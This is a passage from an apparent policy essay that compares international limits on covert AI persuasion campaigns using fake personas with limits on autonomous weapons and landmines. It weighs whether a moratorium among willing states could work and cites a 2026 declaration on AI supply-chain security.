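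Limits on persuasive AI might in some ways be easier to negotiate than limits on autonomous weapons. Militaries expect to need autonomous weapons and may lose battles without them, so they have a strong reason to resist limits. Security services have less reason to defend fake personas, which have so far achieved little, because a government that gives them up loses only a few points of foreign opinion for a few months.

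In other ways, the comparison is too optimistic. Autonomous weapons kill people, so the Red Cross and a large international campaign have pushed governments for years to regulate them. Covert persuasion doesn't kill people, and its victims may never learn of it. The laws of war already forbid an army to attack civilians, whether or not a machine chose the target, whereas most covert persuasion would probably stay lawful if talks on it failed. Opponents of covert persuasion also have to defend a free press, a difficulty that opponents of autonomous weapons don't face.

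### Going ahead without the holdouts

Supporters of a ban can leave a forum that requires consensus and write a treaty with whichever states are willing. After the conventional weapons convention produced only weak rules on landmines in 1996, Canada invited other governments to negotiate a complete ban, and 122 states signed the treaty the next year. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that it was too dangerous to give up a weapon that Russia was using, and they left the treaty.

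Opponents of a limited moratorium on persuasive AI would similarly argue that it would restrain only the governments that least need restraining and leave them exposed to the rest. That argument is weaker here than it is for mines, because a minefield protects the country that lays it, while running fake personas abroad does not protect a country's own voters from Russian personas. A member could stop its covert operations without making its voters easier to persuade, though it would lose a way to influence hostile governments. It would also still need to research detection, which a moratorium on development could forbid. Willing states would therefore do better to renounce covert use than to renounce the models.

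But the members would gain little from one another's promises. Suppose they run only a tenth of the hostile campaigns that each of them faces. The benefit of the agreement then falls to a tenth, and deterring even the patient government in the earlier table would require raising the yearly chance of catching a cheat from 11% to 111%, which is impossible. The members would need another reason to comply, such as access to shared warnings about foreign campaigns, which friendly governments could exchange much more easily than rivals could. The members could also agree to close down firms on their territory that sell fake personas, which would hurt those firms' clients in countries outside the group.

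Groups of willing states are already forming around AI, though not to restrict persuasion. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco to keep sensitive AI technology and components from hostile hands, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). The signatories promised to protect their technology, not to limit their own use of it. China's foreign ministry objected to exclusive "small circles" and called AI the common wealth of humanity. A persuasion moratorium with the same members would leave out Russia, China and Iran. It would include the United States, which secretly targeted Filipinos, and Israel, which reportedly targeted American lawmakers.
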